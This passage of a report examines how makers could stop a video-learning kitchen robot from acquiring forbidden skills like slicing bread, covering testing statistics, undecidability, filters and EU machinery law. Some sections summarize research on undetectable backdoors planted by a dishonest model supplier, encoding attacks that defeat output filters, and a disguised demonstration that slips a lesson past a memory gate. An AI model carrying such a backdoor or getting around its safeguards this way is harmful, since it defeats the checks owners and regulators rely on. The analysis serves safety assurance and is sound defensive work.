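During training, the critic scores the action the policy would take. If the score is high enough, the policy trains only on doing the task; otherwise, it trains only on getting back to safety. The margins come from a model that rates camera images against written criteria, such as how close the nearest obstacle is. The finished robot uses neither the critic nor the rating model, and no filter checks its movements.

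In five simulated environments, this method reduced the average safety cost by 57% compared with SafeVLA, an earlier training method. The share of attempts that reached the goal without a violation rose by 13 percentage points on average, but it was still only 32% in the worst environment and 68% in the best. Tayal and Nambi have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

A policy trained this way can plan a path around a hazard instead of heading toward it until a filter stops the robot. But the limit is in the weights, so later fine-tuning might weaken it, as it can weaken refusals. Nobody appears to have tested whether a video of a person could cause such a policy to act unsafely. A maker could reasonably train the policy for safety and also keep a filter, since the filter would still work if the effect of the training weakened.

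### Weak arms, soft fingers and locked drawers

The robot's body limits every skill, including those it learns later. But limiting its strength is a poor way to prevent slicing while allowing other chores, because a sharp edge cuts with so little force. An arm gentle enough to bump into people safely could still cut them if it held a blade. A force of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, produces a pressure of 0.1 megapascals when a fingertip spreads it over one square centimetre. On two square millimetres of blade, the same force produces 5 megapascals, fifty times as much.

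A force limit low enough to prevent slicing would probably also stop the robot from scrubbing a burnt pan, which is likely to take more force than cutting soft bread. The maker could lower the limit only when the gripper holds a knife, but the robot would then have to recognise the knife, so the limit would no longer be purely physical.

A robot can also learn to do more with weak motors. It might learn to cut with many light strokes, or to wedge the loaf against a wall. It could also use a machine that supplies the force, such as an electric slicer started by a button.

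Soft fingers involve a similar compromise, since they also make some permitted chores harder. 1X seems to accept part of this loss, because its limit on sharp objects means NEO's owner has to load the knives herself. A maker might have her put the knives in a closed basket, which the robot could carry to the dishwasher without holding a blade.

Locking up kitchen knives keeps them from the robot whatever it has learned, as long as it can't also learn to open the lock. A child-safety latch is a weak choice because the robot could learn to open it by watching the owner, and a keypad is weak because the robot's cameras can see the code being entered. A key in the owner's pocket is much better. Even then, the robot could still pick up a bread knife that somebody has left on the counter.

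The table compares these limits on a robot that has already learned four forbidden tasks, assuming that the skill gate allows ordinary picking, placing and pouring, and that the distance filter applies only when the robot holds a knife. The entries are judgements, since nobody appears to have run this comparison.

| Forbidden task | Skill gate | Distance filter | A lock that would help | What the owner loses |
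|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a phone on a lit burner | Allows it | Allows it | A stove that switches off near the robot | Help with cooking |
| Pouring drain cleaner into a mug | Allows it | Allows it | A locked cupboard | Almost nothing |
| Handing a knife to a child | Allows it | Blocks it if the robot detects the knife and the child | A locked knife drawer | Help with putting knives away |
| Slicing a loaf in an empty kitchen | Blocks it only if slicing is a separate module | Allows it | A locked knife drawer | Help with putting knives away |

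Locks are least inconvenient when no permitted chore requires the locked object. A household can lock up its drain cleaner with little inconvenience because the robot never needs it. The bread knife is harder to lock away because it goes through the dishwasher every day. Locking the drawer would help only if the owner also washed the knife herself or kept it in a closed basket until she could put it away.

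## Whether a limit can be verified

A maker that has fitted its kitchen robot with a skill gate, a safety filter or a lock may still have to convince a buyer or regulator that the robot will not slice bread. "This robot can't slice bread" can mean three things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot lacks the skill now | Many failed attempts to make it slice, with its present weights and memory | One success |
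| Nothing it may see will give it the skill | An argument that covers every video and update it could receive in use | One video or update that works |
| It will not slice even if it has the skill | Tests or proofs of the gate, filter and body, using a robot that slices well | One slice that gets past them |

A factory test can show that a robot lacks a skill on the day it ships, but a buyer who reads "cannot use knives" will probably assume that it never will. And if a maker tests a gate meant to block slicing on a robot that cannot slice, the gate will pass even if it does nothing. Engineers should first teach a copy of the robot to slice well, then test whether the gate stops it.

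### What twenty failures show

The *HOST* researchers gave their robot 20 attempts at each new task. Suppose a maker shows its robot a video of slicing, and the robot fails 20 times in a row. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A robot that can slice bread 13.9% of the time, or about one time in seven, has roughly a 5% chance of failing all 20 attempts in a test and so appearing safe.

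| Attempts without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Tests on physical robots are often small. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) tested a real robot arm in sets of 20, 30 and 50 attempts. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot's success rate is below 1% takes 299 attempts without a success, or 473 if it succeeds once. At two minutes an attempt, including the time to replace the loaf, 299 attempts take about ten hours. That is manageable for a company, but showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about a hundred hours.

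The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the camera is slightly out of focus all day, the robot may fail 299 times because of a problem that is gone the next day. The maker would also have to repeat the test after each update.

### One video or every video

Even after 299 failures, the maker knows only about the video it used. Another video might show the loaf from a better angle or the stroke more slowly. Testing 100 videos with 299 attempts each would take 29,900 attempts, or about 1,000 hours, and the maker would still know about only those 100 videos.

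The test could instead use a new video for every attempt, chosen at random from the kind that owners are likely to make. Then 299 failures would show that the average success rate across such videos is below 1%. But the average can be that low even if a few videos work very well. Suppose one video in 1,000 gets the robot to slice 90% of the time and the others never work. The average success rate is then 0.09%, and the robot has about a 76% chance of passing the test. If 100,000 owners then make one video each, about 100 of them will make one that works, and any of them could post it online.

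Testers could also improve the video after each failure, as a determined owner would. They would be more likely to find a video that works, but their attempts would no longer be a random sample, so the formula wouldn't apply. If they found nothing, the maker could report only how hard they had looked.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes how developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it. That evaluation does not cover anything added to a robot's demonstration memory after release.

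Testing can support the claim that a robot lacks a skill now, and it can disprove the claim that nothing will teach the robot that skill. To establish the second claim, a maker needs an argument that also covers videos nobody has tried.

### No checker for every program

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is the best-known reason to doubt that a general argument of this kind exists. It has three premises:

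1. The property in question concerns what a program does, not how somebody wrote it.
2. Some programs have the property and others lack it.
3. A checker has to give the right answer for every possible program, including programs that can use unlimited memory and time.

If all three hold, no such checker can exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI models. A robot can illustrate the proof. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given robot program will ever slice bread. For any other program, such as a search that may never finish, someone could write a robot program that runs the search first and slices bread only when the search ends. Checking whether this robot will ever slice bread would then show whether the search ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer that question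 for all programs, so the bread checker cannot exist.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a verification method that works for every program, but not a proof about a particular one. A maker needs a proof about only one robot, and can design that robot to make the proof easier. Melo and colleagues recommend that engineers do this by starting with components they have proved safe and combining them only in ways that keep them safe.

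The third premise is also false for real robots, whose memory is finite. Melo and colleagues note that an ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation, so if its input has $L$ bits, someone could in principle check all $2^L$ inputs. In practice there are too many to check. A black-and-white picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 bits, so there are about $10^{1233}$ such pictures, and *HOST* takes in a window of 192 video frames at a time. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, similarly concludes that an algorithm can determine whether a fixed, finite system is safe, but that in the worst case the computation is too large to carry out.

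Finite memory therefore makes verification possible in principle, though it may still take far too long. Cleverer methods can sometimes shorten it. Melo and colleagues suggest dividing the inputs into regions in which the network behaves simply and checking each region as a whole. But a robot runs its policy in a loop, and they warn that a program that always finishes can become part of a system that doesn't. They propose forcing the system to stop after a fixed number of steps. A kitchen robot could stop after every chore, but its demonstration memory would still carry lessons from one chore to the next.

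Gumbau Mezquita separately shows that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system certified safe today, whether it will still be safe after its next change to itself. This result does not apply to systems that have stopped changing their behaviour. A robot with fixed weights and a growing memory is still changing in this sense, since it may do something tomorrow that it would not do today.

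However, the result again concerns a method that would have to work for every possible kind of change. It doesn't rule out a proof about one particular kind, such as adding a video to a store, where the maker controls how the video is added.

### Fixed weights, new programs

A maker cannot rule out new skills in its robot just by keeping the robot's weights fixed. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed a single Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with weights that never change. They proved that it can compute anything a computer can compute if it receives the right prompt.

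The prompt contains a program in a very simple language with seven kinds of instruction, such as moving one cell to the left, writing a 1, or jumping to another instruction if the current cell holds a 0. The model carries out one instruction at a time and writes down what it did. It can read this record to work out the state of the computation and what to do next.

The proof depends on several conditions that a real robot doesn't meet. The researchers designed the network for the proof instead of training it on data. They assume exact arithmetic, with more digits of precision for longer computations, and as many written steps as the program needs. The written steps are essential, because earlier work showed that a Transformer that answers immediately cannot even tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. *HOST*'s policy produces a short series of movements without written reasoning,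 so it differs greatly from the network in the proof. A language model that directs a robot's skills and can reason at length is more similar. The proof also concerns computations, not physical movements.

The theorem shows that a maker cannot infer that a robot's abilities are fixed just because its weights are fixed. The maker also needs evidence about those particular weights. The available evidence on robots suggests that their abilities can change while their weights stay fixed. *HOST* had fixed weights and succeeded in 62% of attempts at new tasks after one video. These were ordinary videos of ordinary tasks, not the worst case that an impossibility theorem describes.

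### A trigger that testing cannot find

Many robot makers start from someone else's model, and the supplier might not be honest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes backdoors, hidden mechanisms that let someone with a secret key change a model's output. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The program passes all the bank's tests, but the company can get any loan approved by making a slight change to the application, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

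The first method works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can easily check. The altered model behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester who can run the model but not inspect it has no realistic chance of finding an input on which the two differ.

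The other method is also hard to detect by inspection. For certain simple kinds of network, a dishonest trainer can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers that training uses. An inspector who has all the weights and the training data still cannot efficiently tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one.

The argument assumes that the trainer is malicious, that the model is a suitable kind of classifier, and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. If a similar method worked on robot policies, a supplier could deliver a model that ignored every slicing video except those with a faint pattern in the pixels. The maker could then run 299 million tests instead of 299 and still not find the pattern.

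Goldwasser and colleagues consider three remedies, all of them partial:

- The trainer could prove that it ran the agreed procedure with fair random numbers. This costs much more than ordinary training, and it doesn't help a customer who is also relying on the supplier's expertise to choose the procedure.
- The customer could train the model a little further, but backdoors based on signatures can survive this.
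- The customer could add random noise to each input, which works only if it knows roughly how large the hidden changes are.

An owner who slices bread in front of her robot will not produce a valid signature by accident, so for accidental learning it is a good objection that a worst case is not a typical case. The objection is weaker when an owner keeps trying new videos, and it fails when the supplier designed the worst case and can sell the key. The theorem gives a maker reason to care about who trained its model, but it doesn't suggest that honestly trained models have many hidden skills.

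### Lessons in disguise

A maker that can't prove what the policy will learn might try to control its inputs and outputs instead. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, examined whether a filter can reliably block a language model's harmful text. They start with Rice's theorem but acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, so they prove a second result for texts of limited length.

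The argument assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any code the user describes, and that the user can decode it. It also assumes that a coded version of a banned text should be banned, since the user can recover the original. For any harmless sentence, some code turns a banned text into exactly that sentence, and the filter can't detect whether the user has that code. To be consistent, the filter has to block everything or nothing.

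Glukhov and colleagues note that real models may not be able to apply every code, because they make mistakes, although a tool that runs programs would help them. The result does not apply to a filter that lets through only inputs or outputs on an approved list. Such a filter will never pass anything unexpected, but it makes the model much less useful.

The argument mostly fails for a filter on a robot's movements. A person who knows the code can still use a coded recipe for a poison, but a robot can slice a loaf only by moving the blade through the bread, and no code can replace that movement with a harmless one.

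It is a stronger objection to a gate on the demonstration memory. An owner could film herself drawing a ruler back and forth across a sponge, then ask the robot to do the same with the knife and the loaf. The video would show no knife or bread. Since *HOST* lost only four percentage points with unfamiliar objects, this substitution might work, though nobody appears to have tried it. Only a list of approved videos would prevent it.

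### Checking the filter instead of the policy

Melo and colleagues propose a way to get a guarantee without understanding the model. A separate program, which they call a judge, checks each output, and the system replaces any output that fails with a harmless one that passes. If the model and the judge always finish running, every output of the complete system will pass the judge's check, regardless of how the model works.

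This is the best reply to the impossibility arguments because the maker no longer claims that nothing will teach the robot to slice, and instead tries to show that the robot will not slice even if it has the skill. Whether the weights are fixed no longer matters, and neither does a backdoor in the policy, as long as the judge doesn't depend on the same supplier's model.

This leaves the difficulty of defining the judge, which Melo and colleagues say is the main problem in practice. They add that a guarantee about single outputs may not extend to a system that acts in a loop. Slicing consists of many small movements, few of which would look wrong alone, so a robot's judge has to keep track of the arm's earlier movements. It also has to recognise what it sees. The judge in *HazardArena* blocked 83% of hazardous tasks, which is far from a guarantee.

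Gumbau Mezquita doubts that supervision helps at all, because he thinks any supervisor able to check a fully general AI must itself be fully general and would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This argument assumes that the supervisor has to understand everything the robot might do. Checking that a blade touches only the dishwasher rack and the knife block takes good vision but no general intelligence.

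He also argues that every method of containment sacrifices the system's freedom to change, the speed of the check or the exactness of the guarantee. For a kitchen robot, exactness is probably the easiest to give up. A filter that sometimes stops the robot from carrying a clean knife past a loaf is annoying but not dangerous.

### What a proof about movement covers

Engineers can prove that some filters work. In reachability analysis, they start with the situations they want to avoid, such as a knife within half a metre of a person, and work backwards to find every situation from which the robot can no longer avoid them. Suppose the knife is 55 cm from the owner and moving straight towards her at 0.6 metres per second, and the arm can lose at most 2 metres per second of speed each second. To stop, it needs

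$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{0.6^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.09 \text{ metres}$$

but it has only 5 cm left. The robot has not yet broken the rule, but braking can no longer prevent it from doing so. A controller that takes over before the robot gets into any such situation will keep the rule whatever the policy has learned, including from videos that nobody has made yet.

The proof depends on an accurate description of the world. Ahmed and colleagues point out that reachability analysis and control barrier functions both require engineers to know how the robot and its surroundings move, which they rarely do outside a structured environment. In the example, engineers would need to know how well the arm brakes while holding a heavy pan, where the tip of the knife is and how quickly the owner might step forward.

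To cover slicing, they would also have to describe it as a set of physical situations. "The blade is touching something other than the rack or the block" would be enough, but the proof would cover only what happens after the vision system has identified what the blade is touching. The vision system is a learned model, which a maker can test but not prove correct.

Ahmed and colleagues wanted a guarantee for learned policies that needs no model of the surroundings. They score each position of the arm on whether the camera can see the goal, such as a piece of candy, and on how closely the view resembles those in the training demonstrations. Positions that score well enough on both form a region. A recovery controller then adjusts the policy's movements as little as possible to keep the arm inside it. The mathematics comes from a 1942 theorem by Mitio Nagumo, which requires that the arm never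 move outwards at the edge of the region.

Their "execution guarantee" is that a policy that stays in this region will reach its own best success rate. It assumes that no new object hides the goal and that the arm can follow any clear, direct path. It does not cover whether a grasp will hold. On a real arm that sorted candy, the method raised one policy's success rate from 55–62% to 85–87%. The robot still failed about one time in seven, which is consistent with the guarantee because a policy's best success rate can be below 100%.

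The inequality in the published formula for the recovery controller also seems to be reversed. As printed, it limits how fast the arm may move deeper into the region instead of how fast it may leave. Given the results, this is probably a mistake only in the paper, but an inspector would have to check the software that the robot runs.

This guarantee doesn't help a maker that wants to prevent slicing. It concerns doing a task as well as possible, so if the kitchen robot had learned to slice, the method would help it slice more reliably. The region also consists of arm positions, not tasks, and a robot can wipe the counter and cut bread from many of the same positions.

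### A legal limit on tasks

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require some makers to show something close to what the kitchen robot's maker wants to claim. It applies from 20 January 2027 and has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy. Under section 1.2.1 of Annex III, the control system must not make such a machine perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". The same section forbids the machine or its operator from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, explicitly including changes during a learning phase.

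The rule on task and movement space concerns what the machine does, so a robot that had learned to slice could comply if its gate reliably stopped it from slicing. But the maker's risk assessment must cover hazards that the maker can foresee, at the time of sale, as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, and it must consider misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". A maker may not intend its robot to learn slicing, but it can easily predict that an owner will show the robot how she cuts bread.

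The regulation may not apply to the kitchen robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, but its list of definitions does not include "household appliance". A humanoid that loads a dishwasher is harder to classify than the dishwasher itself, which is clearly a household appliance. The exclusion would not cover the same robot if it were sold to a restaurant.

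Where the regulation does apply, someone has to define the task space. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, points out that the user often decides what a robot does and where, and both change from day to day. He concludes that technical standards will have to settle how the rule works. Until they do, a maker could define the task space as "household chores", which would rule out almost nothing, or as a list of 40 chores, which would remove most of the benefit of learning from video. Movement space is much easier to define, because engineers can state it in metres and enforce it with a filter.

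### Whether a growing memory is self-evolving

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, says it is unresolved whether the term covers only machines that keep learning after they are sold or also those whose training ended before the sale. The wider reading includes any robot with a learned policy, whether or not it has a memory. But Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties, which favours the narrower reading.

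On the narrower reading, a robot with fixed weights and a growing video memory is a borderline case. Its maker could argue that the software stays the same and that a video is an input, like a recipe loaded into a bread machine. The owner also supplies the lesson, so the robot is hardly evolving by itself.

The stronger argument is that the memory counts. The rule covers "behaviour or logic", so a change in behaviour should be enough even if the logic stays the same. The rule also includes machines that are only partially self-evolving. Its purpose supports this reading too. Mahler explains the concern as behaviour that a robot has learned for itself and that goes beyond the original risk assessment. A robot that slices bread after watching a video fits that description, wherever it stored the lesson. The argument is stronger if the robot records and selects the videos itself.

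A maker would not gain much by winning this argument. The ban on hazardous changes to settings or rules applies to all control systems and covers changes made by an operator, and a stored video that tells the robot how to do a task is arguably such a change. The maker also could not easily pass responsibility to the owner, because a "substantial modification" under the regulation is one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and a company that sells a robot that learns from videos has planned for owners to add them.

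According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), manufacturers can assess most products themselves, but six categories need assessment by an independent body. Two of these involve self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A program that finds the knife for a distance filter would need this independent assessment if it kept learning. The policy that loads the dishes probably would not, because it does chores and doesn't perform a safety function. The independent assessment could therefore cover the knife detector but leave out the part of the robot that learns to slice.

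### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, the European Union stopped most of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, from applying directly to machinery. Before this change, some AI safety components in machines would have had to meet the detailed requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must now add matching requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, AI systems that follow standards written for the AI Act can be presumed to meet the machinery rules on high-risk AI.

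The French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP expects in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Critics see a loss of protection. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards, so it must meet strict requirements. The amendment requires a level of safety consistent with the AI Act, so how much protection is lost will depend on what the Commission writes.

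The amendment does not define self-evolving behaviour or explain how to set a task space, which leaves the main questions open for a robot that learns by watching. A separate proposal, in a text from the Council of the European Union (2026), concerns digitalisation and common specifications. Baker McKenzie expected guidance from the Commission during 2026, before most of the rules begin to apply.

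### How a maker could show conformity

Harmonised standards are technical documents, and a maker that follows them is presumed to meet the law. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, advises that until the relevant ones exist, makers should base their risk assessments on current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology. The state of science and technology now includes experiments like *HOST*. A company that relied only on leaving slicing out of the training data would have trouble explaining why it expected the robot not to learn slicing.

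A more convincing case would start with a definition that someone can check. For a restaurant robot, the maker might state that a blade may touch only the dishwasher rack and the knife block. The maker could then prove that the filter enforces this rule when the robot knows where everything is, and test how often the robot is wrong about where things are. The tests would use a copy of the robot that can slice well, with different knives, lighting and loaves, and with people trying to get past the filter.

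Using two safeguards can considerably reduce the testing needed. Showing directly, at 95% confidence, that the robot slices in fewer than one attempt in 1,000 takes 2,995 attempts without a failure of the safeguards. If a gate on the memory and a filter on the blade each get through 99 attempts without a failure, each has a failure rate below 3% at the same confidence. If they fail independently, both will fail together less than 0.09% of the time, a result that takes only 198 attempts. The confidence that both failure rates are below 3% is about 90%, however, instead of 95%. The estimate also depends on the failures being independent, and a greasy camera lens could make both safeguards fail at once.

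If the state of the art makes it impossible to meet one of the regulation's objectives, the maker must come as close as it can. A maker could use this rule to defend a filter that occasionally misses a knife, but the defense would be weak for a memory that accepts any video, because the maker could have left that feature out.

The law also requires makers to enable the recording of safety-related decisions made by software that performs a safety function, and to keep the data for a year. If the gate on the memory counts as such software, investigators could find out when it let a slicing video through. Otherwise, this rule would not require anyone to keep a record of how the robot learned to slice.
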